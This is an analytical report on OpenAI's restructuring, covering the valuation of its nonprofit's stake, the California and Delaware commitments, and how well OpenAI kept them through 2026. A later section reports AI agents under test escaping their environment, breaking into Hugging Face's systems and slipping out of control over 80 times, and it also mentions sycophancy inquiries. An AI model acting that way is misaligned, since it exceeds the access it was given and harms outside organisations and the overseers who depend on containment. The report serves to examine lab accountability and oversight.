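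Other states had mixed results. Nevada's plan merged into Colorado's before anyone had valued it, and Nevada received only $1.5 million. Virginia got $175 million and used it to pay down state debt, which is hard to reconcile with cy pres. Missouri regulators let a plan move about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, later sought to recover the charitable assets, and obtained company stock worth about $400 million for a health foundation. Maryland's insurance commissioner refused a conversion in 2003, and the buyer withdrew.

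Colorado's case is the most useful on price. Competing offers raised the payment for its plan from $100 million to $155 million, and the state's former insurance commissioner, Jack Ehnes, thinks bidding shows a company's value better than hearings or audits. But the plan had already agreed to pay Anthem, its favoured buyer, heavy fees if it sold to anyone else. WellPoint withdrew a $266 million bid when the plan would not say whether it would enforce those terms.

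By the early 2000s, California had more than 20 foundations created from conversions of nonprofit health organizations, with over $7 billion in assets, according to *Health Philanthropy* from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy. The cases in California and Missouri are the closest to OpenAI's. In both, the valuable work first moved into a subsidiary while the charity remained its parent, and regulators saw the problem only later.

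### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on December 8, 2015. Its purpose was to fund AI research and development for the public benefit, and to open source the technology "when applicable", according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The founding certificate dedicated all of OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to that purpose. OpenAI later dropped the words about open source. The petitioners, a group of nonprofits, unions and foundations, argue that OpenAI could not lawfully apply the new wording to gifts it had already received.

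The cost of computing power soon exceeded donations, so in 2019 the board set up a company, OpenAI LP, and moved the staff, research and computing resources into it. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Investors in OpenAI LP could earn up to a fixed cap, and all profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the nonprofit also received a capped stake equal to the fair market value of what it handed over, and that its board commissioned an independent valuation. OpenAI cites a registration renewal from November 2020, some 20 months after it announced the company, as evidence that it reported the change to California.

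After 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had a small stake in the company, the right to all returns above the caps for investors, and full control of the business. It also had the sole right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. The petitioners concede that this structure was technically acceptable because the charity's board stayed in charge, but they argue that control failed in practice when the board tried to remove Altman in 2023.

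On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. Critics thought this failed the cy pres test no matter how much the nonprofit received. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* argued that such work does a lot of good but has little to do with making sure that AGI benefits humanity. A health insurer's charity can pursue its purpose by making grants to clinics, but ProMarket argued that controlling how OpenAI developed AI was itself the charitable purpose, so cash could not replace that control.

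### The campaign against the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, soon after news came out of OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. In December, Meta, one of OpenAI's main competitors, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion. Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI a letter asking for a reply by January 8. The Markup (2025) reported critics' warnings that other start-ups could copy OpenAI and use a charity's tax breaks before becoming businesses.

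In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board rejected the offer. Few people saw it as a disinterested attempt to rescue the charity, because Musk owned a rival lab, xAI. But the offer was much higher than the figure OpenAI was reportedly considering for those assets.

More than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups supported the petition to Bonta on April 9, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. They asked him to follow California's handling of Blue Cross by stopping the restructuring, establishing the full value of the charitable assets, and moving them to an independent nonprofit. Later that month the Not For Private Gain campaign, which included former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. These requests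 conflicted. An independent charity with a large endowment would be free of Altman's influence but would have no say over the models, while a nonprofit that kept control would still have much the same directors as the company it was supposed to supervise.

On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would retain control after all. Ten days later its lawyers answered the petition, saying it echoed the arguments of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. They also promised Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors, and that it could remove them at any time and veto any sale of the company or change to its mission.

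OpenAI needed a quick settlement because, according to Fortune, it had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A long delay could therefore hurt the company almost as much as losing in court. The attorneys general also had a reason to settle, because the extent of California's authority over a charity incorporated in Delaware was open to argument. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that they would leave that question aside during a period of "productive cooperation".

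The settlement came in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares it with the two earlier versions:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board manages it | The nonprofit has none beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The Foundation appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
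| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, and all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares |
| What attorneys general can supervise | The whole enterprise, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the company | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the new commitments |

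Microsoft's licence changed in the same week. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI has arrived, whichever comes first. Its wider rights no longer end if AGI arrives.

### What the nonprofit's stake was worth

Early reports put a low value on the nonprofit's share. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cites reports of $37.5 billion, and in January 2025 the Financial Times put it at about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and were discussing a valuation of $340 billion, so $30 billion was about 9% to 19% of the company. That would have been a poor price for the nonprofit, which was also giving up control, and Musk's group offered more than three times as much.

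Musk's bid was the closest thing to the market test that Ehnes recommends. It had obvious weaknesses, since Musk was suing OpenAI and would have gained power over a competitor. A charity's board may also refuse a high price if selling would harm the mission. Still, the bid was better evidence of what someone would pay for control of OpenAI than a private estimate made for the side that wanted to buy.

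Outside groups wanted the nonprofit to receive more. When OpenAI later proposed a $100 billion stake, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, urged California and Delaware to reject it. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition estimated that the nonprofit's assets were worth at least $180 billion, according to the Economic Security Project.

Most of the difference between $30 billion and the final stake of $130 billion may be growth in the company. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025, so without any negotiation a 19% share would have risen to about $95 billion and a 9% share to about $45 billion. On those numbers, the campaign and the two attorneys general gained the charity roughly $35 billion to $85 billion. Both sums are large compared with the Blue Cross settlement, but neither is close to the full $100 billion difference.

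The harder comparison is with what the nonprofit gave up. Its right to all profit above the caps was worth nothing if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if OpenAI did extremely well. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the caps would have let investors keep about $272 billion in total. If that is right, a rough comparison is possible:

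| Value of OpenAI | Left for the nonprofit above the caps | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The new stake is worth more to the charity than the old arrangement only if OpenAI is valued below about $368 billion, and OpenAI was already worth more than that when the deal closed. By this calculation, thezvi's claim that the charity lost more than $250 billion is true only if OpenAI is worth more than about $705 billion. These figures are rough because OpenAI has not published the caps and Levine's estimate predates later investments, which would have raised the total that investors could keep. The calculation also ignores the warrant.

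OpenAI answers that the caps made it harder to raise money. It told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had insisted on changing it. If so, the nonprofit traded a large share of a company that could not raise enough money for a smaller share of one that could. The weakness in this answer, as thezvi argues, is that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on old shares, whose holders had agreed to the caps when they invested.

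Neither state has given the public much evidence for judging whether the nonprofit received fair value. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, but her announcement of the result contains no estimate of what the nonprofit's position was worth. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives no figure either. Clause 22 records that Bonta's decision relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says independent financial advisers counselled the board, which then approved the terms unanimously. Nearly all of those directors were about to join the board of the company on the other side of the deal.

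The warrant may also distort the Foundation's judgement. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that a reward for tenfold growth in 15 years gives the charity a reason to favour speed even when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

### The California memorandum

The six-page memorandum has 28 clauses and took effect when both sides signed it. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The most important clauses cover the company's directors, safety, and the information the attorney general receives.

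Under Clause 2, the Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. Clause 7 also lets the Foundation veto any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company or its main assets, and almost any new class of voting shares. The Foundation loses this veto too if it gives up the shares.

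The memorandum leaves out a second way to remove directors, which is in the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, investors and employees other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares. To dismiss a director without the Foundation's support, holders of about nine tenths of those shares would have had to agree, including Microsoft, which held 27% of the company. That is unlikely for now, but it becomes easier as new funding rounds dilute the Foundation's stake.

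Clause 8 contains the mission-only rule for safety and security and applies it to everything the Safety and Security Committee does. Not For Private Gain points out that the rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Clause 9 gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. Under clause 11 the committee can stop a release even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If it doubts the company's tests, it can hold the model back without showing that a threshold was wrong. The exact scope of the approval right is less certain because it follows OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, which is apparently described in a board resolution of September 15, 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The attorney general receives the contract,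 so his office can at least check later changes against it.

Clause 13 has had little attention but could help the committee considerably. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director of the nonprofit but may not sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and receive its papers. Clause 14 requires the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board. Most of the nonprofit's eight or so directors would still have duties to both organisations. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on those duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

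**Reports and meetings.** The company must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. This goes further than Delaware law, which requires only a statement to shareholders, but the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain. Senior staff must also be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year.

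The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period begins only once the notice includes all material facts, which makes it difficult to use up the time by withholding information. Three weeks is still short for a regulator, given that Delaware's review of the original deal took 384 days. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only for these transactions, so Bonta would need other funding to have specialists examine a model release.

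Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum states no penalties, such as a fine for a late report or an automatic consequence for ignoring the safety committee. It also gives Attorney General Bonta no independent power to delay a model. His notice rights don't cover a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares, and it is unclear whether they cover surrendering the Class N shares, which might not count as a change of control. Clause 12 commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" on teenagers' safety. But clause 28 reserves all of Bonta's other rights, so ordinary charity law still applies to anything the memorandum leaves out.

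### The Delaware statement

Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, conditional on OpenAI's commitments, rather than signing an agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists three aims: to put the public safety mission ahead of profit, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to ensure that the nonprofit is treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

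Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain's notes match most of the important clauses one to one, including those on safety decisions, the committee's powers, annual reports, notice and paid experts. The two states put different weight on the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions, while California's clause 4 commits the company to publish it. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would bind the company legally only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

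When two states supervise a lab, each can act alone, which offers some protection if the other loses interest. The lab can also try to play one state off against the other.

### How critics and supporters judged the deal

Most of the suspicion concerned California's own interests. The memorandum's first commitment is that OpenAI will keep both headquarters in the state, and its opening recitals mention thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion in yearly economic benefit and future tax revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that they had considered doing so if the state obstructed the restructuring, though a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Altman denied making a threat. San Jose Inside expressed the suspicion about the agreement in its headline, *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney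 General*.

There is little evidence that California traded charitable assets for jobs. OpenAI's promise to stay in the state is weaker than it looks, because the directors' duties to the mission override it. More importantly, Delaware settled for almost the same safety and control terms, even though it gained nothing from OpenAI's offices being in San Francisco. Delaware does have its own stake as the legal home of most large American companies, and its governor celebrated OpenAI's ten years there in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025). Neither state could be entirely indifferent to whether OpenAI stayed, so an attorney general in that position would do well to publish the valuation.

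In 1995, Judith Bell, then a campaigner at Consumers Union, called California's Blue Cross settlement "basically a victory". Thirty years later, at the San Francisco Foundation, she told LAist (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*) that OpenAI's deal had "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The comparison is fairer on independence than on money, since new people held most of the seats at Blue Cross's grant-making foundation, but outside investors had paid for much of OpenAI's growth and had a claim to part of its value. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company.

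The review of OpenAI's restructuring lasted more than a year, although Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the deal "hastily arranged" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

Supporters compare the result with the December 2024 plan. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that puts safety first, and Taylor wrote that the changes made after talks with both offices had left the company better off. Not For Private Gain still thinks the restructuring contradicts the charitable mission, but calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Even thezvi, who calls the financial terms theft, is reasonably happy with the control rights and thinks they could matter more than the money if they last. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expects the safety committee to have a "pretty active role" but says this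 depends on who its members are and how independent they are of OpenAI.

The control terms seem to deserve the praise, though they may also have suited OpenAI's managers. The Financial Times reported that the company was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. *Not For Private Gain* warns that if most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, those rights would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

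The financial terms are harder to defend, but they may not be final. Bonta relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and agreed not to object on the condition that it had left out no material facts. If a court case or leaked document showed that the nonprofit's directors had seen a much higher valuation, that condition would fail. California's regulators reopened the Blue Cross transfer after first approving it without requiring any payment to charity, and a future attorney general could try the same with OpenAI.

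## Checking whether a lab keeps its commitments

In October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office announced that the concessions it had won from OpenAI would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Less than 13 months later the same office sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company for endangering the public. Outsiders can now compare, for the first time, what a charity-controlled lab promised two states with what it did in the months between.

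### Turning promises into questions

Most commitments in the California memorandum are too general to check as written, so a reviewer has to turn each one into a question they could answer from a document or an event. For example, "The committee may halt a release" becomes "Has the committee ever delayed a model?", which the reviewer could answer from board minutes or a sworn statement. The reviewer then marks each commitment as kept, broken or impossible to judge from outside.

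People tend to avoid marking a commitment as impossible to judge, and rely on trust or suspicion instead. In its September 2026 review, the Not For Private Gain campaign assessed 20 commitments. It called five compliant, eight "presumed compliant", three potentially noncompliant, one partly kept and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. "Presumed compliant" mostly meant that nobody outside the lab had seen a breach. One of those eight is the promise of regular meetings with the attorney general's office, and neither side has published anything about those meetings. A stricter reviewer would mark nearly all eight as impossible to judge.

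The table applies the stricter marks to eight clauses and adds what has happened since September.

| Clause of the California memorandum | Question | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, control | Does the Foundation alone still appoint the company's directors? | In September it held its Class N shares, and the company had not amended its certificate of incorporation | Kept |
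| 8, mission first | Do directors consider only the mission in safety decisions? | The rule is in the certificate, but the directors' reasoning is private | Impossible to judge |
| 9, approval right | What can the safety committee veto? | OpenAI has not published the contract | Impossible to judge |
| 11, halting releases | Has the committee delayed a model? | Its chair testified to two formal delays | Kept |
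| 13, resources | Does the Foundation have the staff it needs for oversight? | No known staff for this work | Impossible to judge, but the signs are poor |
| 14, second seat | Did a second director join only the Foundation's board within a year? | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 | Kept |
| 15, independence | Are most of the company's directors independent? | Only Altman works there, but six of the nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market | Impossible to judge without the board's definition |
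| 17, annual report | Has the company reported on its mission within a year? | No sign of a report | Apparently broken |

The three promises marked as kept are the easiest to check, since that only means confirming that a seat is filled or a share class exists. It is much harder to find out whether anyone uses these powers well. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt about clauses 9 and 13 by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right and the agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff. Neither document should reveal much about OpenAI's models.

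The missing annual report is the clearest failure. It is more than five weeks late if the year began when OpenAI's restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, though the company could argue that a report published before the end of December would still be annual.

An empty report would be worse than a late one, and the company's board will be describing its own choices. Not For Private Gain has listed eight topics the report should cover, but clause 17 requires none of them. They include what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, how directors handle their duties to two boards, and figures for the resources the committee has received.

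### The safety committee's record

The best evidence so far of how the Safety and Security Committee works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that other requests for data had also held up releases, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

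The delays probably happened, since Kolter was under oath and Musk's lawyers had every reason to challenge him. But OpenAI has not disclosed when or why they happened. The committee's powers follow a practice from before the restructuring, so one or both delays may be older than the commitments. The company's lack of resistance may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

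The committee consists of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own. The Foundation's chair, Taylor, named its first full-time hires in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, the known recruits work on grants and general operations. They include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads the programme on helping society withstand the effects of AI. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

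Taylor's testimony suggests that this was a choice. When lawyers at the trial asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This division of labour can reasonably be defended, because clause 13 lets the Foundation borrow the company's researchers free of charge, and a second research department would waste charitable money. But anyone the committee borrows depends on the company for pay and promotion. A few analysts on the Foundation's own payroll would avoid that problem and cost almost nothing by its standards.

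The overlap between the two boards has shrunk only slightly. In July 2026 the Foundation added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also joined the company's board. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both OpenAI customers. In September, Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, joined only the Foundation's board. He and Kolter are now the only ones of its 11 directors who are not also on the company's board.

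The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published around the first anniversary of the deal, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing fits that, but the appointment came almost seven weeks before the deadline, and a public relations motive would not make him a less useful director. He can ask the company technical questions that a banker might not think of. His influence still depends on persuasion, because nine directors with duties to both organisations can outvote him and Kolter on anything that comes before the full board. Boards also normally choose the members of their own committees.

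### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". An internal server had a problem on July 4, which OpenAI fixed before resuming testing three days later. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on July 16. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and told the public on July 21. By October 2 it had alerted more than 100 groups to rogue activity by its agents, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

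Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the June warnings before July 21. The company has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. The committee is the right body to do this under the memorandum, but it is examining a failure it may have had a duty to prevent. OpenAI's known commitments to the two states do not require it to tell either attorney general about an incident, although state AI safety law has its own reporting duties.

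The incident exposed two weaknesses in the commitments. First, Clause 8 specifies what directors may consider in a safety decision, but employees decided to continue the tests in June and resume them in July. If those decisions never reached a director, the clause did not affect them. Second, the committee's known interventions concern releases, and these models were unreleased. The committee's approval right may cover internal tests, since its remit includes model development, but this depends on the unpublished contract.

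Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because the company noticed signs of trouble early and dealt with them badly. OpenAI disclosed a good deal afterwards. It published a technical report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own investigation.

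### Who investigated, and under which law

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4, 2026. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, who led the group, complained that OpenAI had played down the breach and been vague in public. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states told the company to keep all its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. A letter cannot compel any of this, but a company that destroys records after receiving one takes a serious legal risk.

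Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, signed the letter and later that month issued a subpoena, which does have legal force. The Free Press Journal reports that he wants to know whether OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" broke Alabama's consumer protection law. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions. Those letters have no legal force either, unless the committee follows them with subpoenas.

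| Authority | Step | Date in 2026 | Power or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states, led by Iowa | Letter to OpenAI | August 4 | No compulsion; the states cited consumer protection and data privacy law |
| Alabama | Subpoena | August | Consumer protection law |
| Senate subcommittee members | Letters to Altman | After the breach | Congressional oversight, without compulsion |
| California | Subpoena, then a lawsuit | October 1 and November 16 | Unfair competition law and public nuisance |
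| Federal Trade Commission | Civil demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | October 14 | Consumer protection law |
| Delaware | Subpoena | By November 2 | Unclear |

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena in early October. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

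The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also objected to the state singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found. Whoever is right, the memorandum already entitled Bonta's office to meet OpenAI's senior staff every quarter, but he still needed subpoenas, so a right to meetings is a weak substitute for a right to documents.

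The suit weakens the suspicion that California went easy on OpenAI to keep its jobs and taxes. Bonta sued even though the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Why consumer law did the work

California makes one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither is a charity-law claim. California could in principle use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, because it covers any "unlawful" practice, but the state's published account of the case focuses on misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems. Delaware's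 inquiry may be different. Baker (2026) notes in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state served its subpoena a year after approving the restructuring, and Delaware is one of only two states that hold commitments from OpenAI.

Consumer law has practical advantages. Any state where OpenAI has customers can use it, while charity supervision of OpenAI falls mainly to California and Delaware. Unlike the memorandum, it provides for penalties. It also applies to labs of any legal structure. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sent the same kind of demand to Anthropic, which has no controlling charity for an attorney general to supervise. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

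The penalties may be small, however. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the Foundation and the company would together owe $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total many times larger. The state's other requests matter more, because it wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A fine on the Foundation would also come out of charitable money, which is an odd way to punish a charity's directors for weak oversight.

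Consumer law deals with whether OpenAI misled or endangered the public, so it also leaves out the central question of charity law, which is whether the Foundation's directors supervised the company, gave their committee enough staff and put the mission first when they had to choose. None of the inquiries, except perhaps Delaware's, seems to address that question, although Bonta has the power to investigate it and negotiated the commitments that make it easier to answer.

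### The separate inquiry by 42 states

A larger investigation, which concerns ChatGPT's users, began before the Hugging Face incident. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. Lyn (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the subpoena covers advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to cooperate.

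Florida sued OpenAI and Altman at the start of June, claiming that they knowingly released an unsafe product. In October eight attorneys general filed another consumer protection suit, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These cases bear on clause 12, a loosely worded commitment on teenagers' safety that Not For Private Gain marks as partly kept. The states suing OpenAI need to show only that it broke their own laws, not that it broke a promise to California.

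### The critics' grades and OpenAI's account

Five people at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the Not For Private Gain review. The campaign opposed OpenAI's restructuring from the start, but its review grades clause by clause and credits OpenAI where there is evidence, as with Kolter's delays. The *OpenAI Report Card* probably comes from the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, since it cites its writers' own May 2026 letter to Bonta and the coalition sent him one that month. It judges OpenAI more by the deal's purpose than by its wording, and concludes that the nonprofit met the "minimum requirements" for control but not the intent.

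The two reviews disagree about the mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* faults OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, while Not For Private Gain marks the mission clause as kept because nothing has changed since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's mark fits the clause better, since the founding documents already lacked the word "safely". The *OpenAI Report Card* has a stronger complaint that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including the one that prepared for severe risks, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. No clause protects a particular team, but a company that puts the mission first in safety decisions ought to be able to explain why it closed each one.

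OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and says it has changed course since. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that, in an essay of November 30, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, at a real competitive disadvantage. If the board made that decision for the reasons OpenAI gives, it is the best evidence so far that clause 8 works, but only OpenAI can confirm that evidence.

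OpenAI's other main step is easier for outsiders to follow. On the day California sued, the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It gives outsiders closer access than anything in the memorandum, but OpenAI set it up voluntarily and neither state has a stated right to require it to continue.

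Around the start of October, however, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, while a member of Congress suggested they were whistleblowers. The public evidence does not settle which description is right. Either way, the dismissals probably make other employees more cautious, and reviewers rely on employees for much of what a company does not publish. Watchdogs without such help can only check what a lab has promised to release. In September one of them, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest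 model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

### Would Foundation control survive a stock market listing?

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and its finance chief has told employees that it will go public in 2027 or sooner. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts its valuation at $852 billion. The Foundation's formal control does not depend on the size of its stake, because its Class N shares give it the right to appoint directors. American exchanges accept such arrangements, and Google and Facebook both listed with special voting shares.

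Selling new shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director without the Foundation's consent, though the threshold would still be high. When the restructuring closed, removal needed about 90% of all other shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that the March 2026 funding round may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the threshold to about 86%. If a listing then added new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to about 20% and the threshold to about 83%. Investors rarely agree to that extent. They could also remove only three of the current nine directors in any 12 months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

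OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares could have a larger effect. The company has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, including the Foundation's. If all the shares came from the Foundation, the charity would lose more than a fifth of its holding.

The greater danger is that the Foundation gives up its powers voluntarily. Its board can surrender the Class N shares, and bankers or large investors may well argue that a simpler structure would raise the share price. Nine of the 11 directors who would decide also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would profit from a higher price too, so even directors who think only of the charity would feel some of the same pressure. After a listing, the safety committee would know that any delay it ordered could cut the company's value by billions within hours. The mission-only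 rule in clause 8 would give directors a legal answer to angry shareholders, so OpenAI has good reason to state it prominently when it sells shares.

If OpenAI listed its shares, securities rules would generally require it to publish its important contracts, including those with major shareholders. Reviewers might then be able to read the committee's contract and the staffing agreement, perhaps with some parts blacked out. The exchanges might require less board independence than the memorandum does. They exempt a company from most of their rules on independent directors when one holder has more than half the votes for the board, and OpenAI would appear to qualify. Clause 15's promise of an independent majority would then matter more than it does now.

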